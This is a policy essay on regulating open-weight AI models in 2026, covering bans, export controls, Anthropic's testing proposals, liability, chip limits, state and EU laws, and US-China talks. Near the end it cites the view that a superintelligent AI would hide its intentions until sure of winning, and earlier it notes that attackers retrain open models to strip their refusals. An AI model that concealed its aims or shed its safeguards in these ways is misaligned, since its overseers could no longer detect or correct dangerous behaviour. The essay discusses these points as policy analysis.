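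Such a ban would reduce *g*, because Chinese developers would lose American customers. It would hardly affect misuse, because criminals would keep their copies of the models and attackers in other countries wouldn't be subject to the ban. Law-abiding users such as hospitals would delete their copies, and some defenders would lose a tool they use against attacks. Hugging Face investigated the July break-in with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, after leading American models had refused its requests.

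A ban on American labs publishing weights would apply before a model is released, but it would leave the Chinese labs that lead in open-weight models free to continue. Just Security argues that ending American open-weight development would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models, since most governments, universities and start-ups can't build their own.

Export controls face a similar problem. Another Just Security article points out that developers would have to check who downloads a model, which would end open access but do little about domestic misuse. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

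A rule about the model itself therefore has to take effect before publication. Afterwards, governments can still control other things an attacker needs, for example by requiring screening of DNA orders.

### Anthropic's position

Dario Amodei's statement of July 2026 rejected a ban and proposed three other measures.

The greater of the two dangers in Anthropic's statement is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, builds more powerful AI than the United States and uses it for lasting military superiority or extreme repression. Amodei argues that open weights are irrelevant to this danger, since the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security ministry. The lesser danger is that models are misused for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their developers didn't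 intend. He thinks open weights may be riskier than closed ones for this second danger, wherever they come from.

The three measures are:

1. **Chips.** The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should stop smuggling.
2. **Distillation.** It should deter companies from copying American models on an industrial scale.
3. **Testing.** Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to undergo tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

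Amodei disputes the July industry letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He wants tests to settle such questions and says testing would have to be global to work. He thinks China might agree to it because biological weapons threaten China too. By September he was also calling for AI companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models, and for coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible, in an essay that Ferguson (2026) quotes in *AIpocalypse Now*.

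Critics accuse Anthropic of self-interest, saying it wants rules that it can afford and its smaller rivals can't. Amodei replies that protecting American companies from competition "has never been my goal", and the exemption for weaker models is meant to spare small developers. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls the exemption a genuine attempt to answer the charge, but says AI labs shouldn't set the thresholds alone. The firm is harsher about distillation, because AI companies that object to others copying their outputs have faced lawsuits over training on allegedly pirated books. It also considers the argument about China a matter of US policy rather than safety, since Anthropic sells its models to the American military.

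The exemption doesn't fully answer the charge, because it would protect a university but not Anthropic's serious competitors, such as Moonshot, Z.ai and Meta, which would all have to take the tests. The same test would also stop more open models than closed ones, since a developer can still sell a dangerous closed model with filters and account checks but can't enforce them once it publishes the weights. Anthropic would probably gain from this, though the difference in treatment reflects the greater control developers have over closed models. The tests could still be necessary despite Anthropic's conflict of interest, but the conflict is a good reason for somebody else to set the thresholds.

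### Mandatory tests and tiers

Requiring a model to pass a test before release makes precautions profitable. In an earlier example, a developer could spend 4 on precautions to cut the expected harm from 100 to 40, and it bore 5% of that harm. Suppose that release is worth 10 to the developer. Without a rule, it gains 10 − 5 = 5 if it skips the precautions and 10 − 4 − 2 = 4 if it takes them, so it skips them. If the model would fail a compulsory test without the precautions, the developer gains nothing by skipping them, so it takes them and gains 4.

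A common test would also weaken the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic lab would no longer decide for everyone. But all the labs would depend on one tester. A regulator that relied on the Japanese institute's mistaken first score for GLM-5.3 would have approved the release, and correcting the score later could not have undone it. Because attackers will retrain the model to remove its refusals, testers would have to do the same, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

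Özcan and colleagues propose releasing models in tiers according to their assessed risk, instead of simply passing or failing them. A harmless model might go straight to the public, one with strong cyber abilities might go to defenders six months before the public, and one that helped people make biological weapons might never leave its developer's computers. The middle tier would help with the problem of timing, because a lab that waits alone may lose its customers to a rival, but it loses much less if every lab with a similar model has to wait too.

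Both proposals fail if they don't cover every capable lab, because one untested release is enough to create the shared risk. An American rule would be much more useful for abilities that American open-weight models reach first, but there are few such abilities in late 2026.

In the United States, a licence to publish might also conflict with the right to free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but would still build the constitutional protections for speech into any licensing system. When American courts allow officials to review speech in advance, they generally require a quick decision and prompt access to a judge. Those requirements would be difficult to meet if the licence depended on a test that takes months.

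### Liability and rewards

Liability increases *s* by making the developer compensate victims. In theory, this is the most direct solution to a commons problem. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would weigh *g* against all of *H*, and it could choose its own precautions without waiting for a regulator.

In practice, a company that is liable for harm from its released model might pay very little. Suppose that release is worth 3 to the company and causes harm of 100, but a court can collect at most 20 because that is all the company is worth. If investigators can identify the attacker's model only one time in ten, the expected payment is 2, and the company still expects to profit from release.

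Mishcon de Reya notes that there is no precedent for deciding whether a developer was negligent in releasing a frontier open-weight model that later enabled a large attack. The developer could argue that others would have released similar models anyway, so the attacker could have used one of those. This defence might work, and it would get stronger with each release. A victim would also struggle to collect from a company with all its assets in China. Governments could make American hosting companies liable instead, but attackers who run the weights themselves don't need a host.

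Compulsory insurance would partly solve the problem of small companies, because an insurer would have to charge for the risk in advance. Insurers have little experience to base a price on. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and wants it to require the same for the most severe AI risks. The prices would be rough, but nobody currently has to estimate *H*.

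Governments can also pay developers to release models safely. Hedlin suggests that the US government promise a total of tens of billions of dollars to American labs that deliver frontier open-weight models meeting set standards of performance and safety. A lab would get nothing until it delivered. This would reward safe releases without restricting anybody, so it would be politically easier than a ban. But it wouldn't affect a lab in another country that released a dangerous model for its own reasons.

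### Chips and distillation

Limits on chips and distillation apply even earlier, making dangerous models harder to build. They appeal to the United States because they don't require a foreign developer's cooperation.

Mishcon de Reya considers computing power the only thing governments can realistically control, because chips, unlike software, are scarce and traceable. Amodei expects limits on chips to keep Chinese models behind American ones, which would also indirectly help prevent misuse. Smuggling weakens these limits.

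Chip controls may also make releasing weights more attractive. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) points out that with few chips, Chinese companies find it hard to serve their users while also training the next model. A company in that position has less to lose by publishing the weights and letting others run them. The controls might therefore make Chinese models weaker but more likely to be released openly.

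Distillation is harder to stop. The copier needs only the stronger model's answers, which it can buy through many accounts. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks a closed lab's best legal claim is usually breach of contract, but the lab's terms of service don't bind people who never agreed to them, such as someone who got the answers from a third party. Closed labs can watch for suspicious customers and close their accounts, at the risk of shutting out honest ones.

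Limits on distillation would give defenders more time. By Commey's formula, a 20-week head start works about 46% of the time if defenders need six months on average. Extending it to eight months would raise that to about 58%. Hedlin instead proposes that closed labs sell American open-weight labs the right to train on their models' answers. This would make American open models more competitive with Chinese ones, but it would also shorten the time between a closed model and its open equivalent, unless the contracts excluded dangerous abilities.

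### US federal rules

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency, advised the government not to restrict open weights yet, but to monitor their risks and be ready to act.

The export rules have mostly followed that approach. In January 2025 BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, placed controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but not on open weights, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. The rule also exempts any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model, according to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Each stronger open release would therefore free more closed models from control. There is little point in guarding a model when anyone can download a better one, but the exemption lets the least cautious developer set the limit for all the others. BIS doesn't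 currently enforce the rule, according to Tech Policy Press.

On 12 June 2026 the US government used its export powers to order Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this step unprecedented. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic had agreed to extra safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the order was hard to sustain while similar abilities were available elsewhere. Still, the order took two of the world's most capable models offline, which it could not have done if their weights had already been published.

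The government's testing programme also applies only to closed models. An executive order in early June set up a voluntary review of models before release, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). Classified tests of cyber ability help decide which models the review covers. According to Mondaq, developers can work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who get those models early. This in effect gives defenders access first. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that the review's framework covers only closed models, though officials may add open ones later, sources told Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). Outsiders can't check the details because the White House decided to share the framework only with selected companies, Forlini (2026) reported.

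Excluding open models gives developers a small incentive in the wrong direction, since a lab can avoid the review by publishing its weights. The incentive would be much stronger if the review were compulsory. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) expects the distinction between open and closed models to become harder to defend as their cyber abilities converge. GLM-5.3 came close to closed models within weeks. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explained the exclusion by saying that the administration seems to fear a "closed AI oligopoly" more than Chinese competition.

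### State and European laws

The main state and European laws do cover open-weight models. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) sets out the requirements in New York and California:

| Law | Large developers it covers | Main duties | Enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Those with a frontier model and over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Fines |
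| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Those with a frontier model and over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| EU AI Act | Those whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 training operations | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and orders to withdraw a model from the EU market |

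The two state laws mostly require disclosure, so a developer can publish its framework, follow it and still release dangerous weights. The revenue threshold may leave out a young company with a very capable model. A developer of open weights will often have no incident to report, because it can't see what people do with their copies.

The EU AI Act spares open-source developers some paperwork, but not if their models pose systemic risk, so the developer of a frontier open-weight model has the same safety duties as the developer of a closed one. European officials can also order a model's withdrawal, a serious threat that might persuade a company that wants European customers to test more carefully before a release. After the release, though, a withdrawal order affects only people and companies that obey the law.

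A proposed US federal law, known as Frontier, would adopt much of the Californian and New York approach nationally. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in his newsletter *AI #179 Part 2* that it would permanently override state laws without requiring developers to keep catastrophic risk below any particular level. The bill would also create an emergency power to shut models down. Once weights are public, this power has the same weakness as a European withdrawal order.

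### China and the 2026 talks

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so China's government has more influence over releases than any other government. Webster has no doubt that the government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. It allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so it presumably judged their risks acceptable.

In Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping called for China to encourage open source. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them. Xi followed the call with a point about security and "controllability", and he ended by urging better protection against loss of control. The phrase about openness also dates from a 2017 plan, before large language models existed. Webster therefore disagrees with some observers who took the call as a firm commitment to open weights.

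Openness has served China well so far by spreading Chinese technology around the world, attracting investors and talent, and putting pressure on the high prices of American companies. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end it, because the state already watches domestic networks closely. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is more likely to do so, and in mid-August he noted that Chinese models were still well behind in offensive cyber skills. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 later that month. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026).

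Governments have better incentives than labs in one respect, because they bear more of the harm. If a release caused 100 units of harm, spread evenly across the world's people, China would bear about 17, while a lab might bear 2 or 5. If the release were worth 10 to China as a whole, allowing it first would leave the country 7 worse off. But if an American lab has already released a similar model, China suffers the 17 anyway and gains 10 by releasing too. China would therefore do best to hold back as long as it expected the United States to do the same, and a believable agreement could create that expectation.

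An agreement about publication would be unusually easy to verify because published weights, unlike a training run, can't be hidden, and the other side can download and test them the same day. The United States and China could also cover nearly every frontier lab by each enforcing the rule on its own companies. Hedlin adds that the two countries' commitments would be easier to compare if both had frontier open-weight models. If the United States had none, China might see a proposed limit as an attempt to cripple its industry.

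The talks have been much less specific. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The incident channel might help if an open-weight model were involved in an attack. Nothing announced so far commits either country to testing models before publication.

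### Waiting for a first disaster

Since agreement is so difficult, Scott Alexander suggests in *Open Questions On Open Weights* that people worried about open weights shouldn't use their political influence to push for restrictions yet. He thinks the public hates preparing for disasters but readily acts, and often overreacts, once one has begun. Campaigning early would therefore be worthwhile only if the first disaster came too late to serve as a warning.

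He thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI meets that condition, because such an AI would hide its intentions until it was sure to win. He doesn't think hacking does, because although criminals might do billions of dollars of damage, governments would then act long before the internet collapsed. He applies the same reasoning to biology. Most bioterrorists have killed nobody, and AI will make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. The first small AI-assisted attack would cause a panic and bring restrictions. If defenders unexpectedly coped, the world would keep the benefits of open models.

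The main objection, which Alexander raises himself, is that attempts at bioterrorism are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that no small attack may happen in time to serve as a warning. Suppose there is one AI-assisted attempt every two years on average, and models take one year to go from doubling the danger to multiplying it by a thousand. The chance of no attempt in that year is e^(−0.5), or 61%. Alexander also expects AI to make attempts more frequent, and if they become four times as frequent, the chance falls to 14%. But an attempt works as a warning only if people notice it and learn that AI helped. If that happens with half of these more frequent attempts, the chance of no warning is 37%, which is high when the next event could be a pandemic.

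Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) at Harvard's Belfer Center, in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, make nine falsifiable predictions about the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack that uses AI, and examine how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to it. They count an attack as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Stephen Casper told Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that the attacker would probably use either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards.

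If he is right, the first disaster may not have the effect Alexander expects. An attack with a closed model might lead to stricter rules for hosted services but not for open weights. If the attacker ran an open-weight model privately, investigators might never find out. Large losses also don't always cause panic. Amazon published Ergo's weights only weeks after the Binance theft, but this is weak evidence against Alexander because the theft wasn't terrorism and has no known link to open weights.

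Even a clear warning would come after the weights were public. Suppose someone uses a model in an attack six months after its release, and a law takes another year to pass. Developers will have had 18 months to publish better models, and the law can't remove any of them. In cybersecurity, defenders can still patch their systems against those models, so waiting for a warning is a reasonable risk. In biology, the danger would last until countries had better vaccines, masks and ventilation, so the case for acting before publication is much stronger.

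Waiting to prepare rules could also hurt supporters of open weights. Breaking Defense (2026) warns that a major attack could bring heavy and unpredictable regulation, including limits on distributing models. A government that isn't ready to restrict releases can still train testers, agree on thresholds with other countries and draft the law in advance. These preparations would place almost no burden on open-weight developers and would make a hurried ban after an attack less likely.
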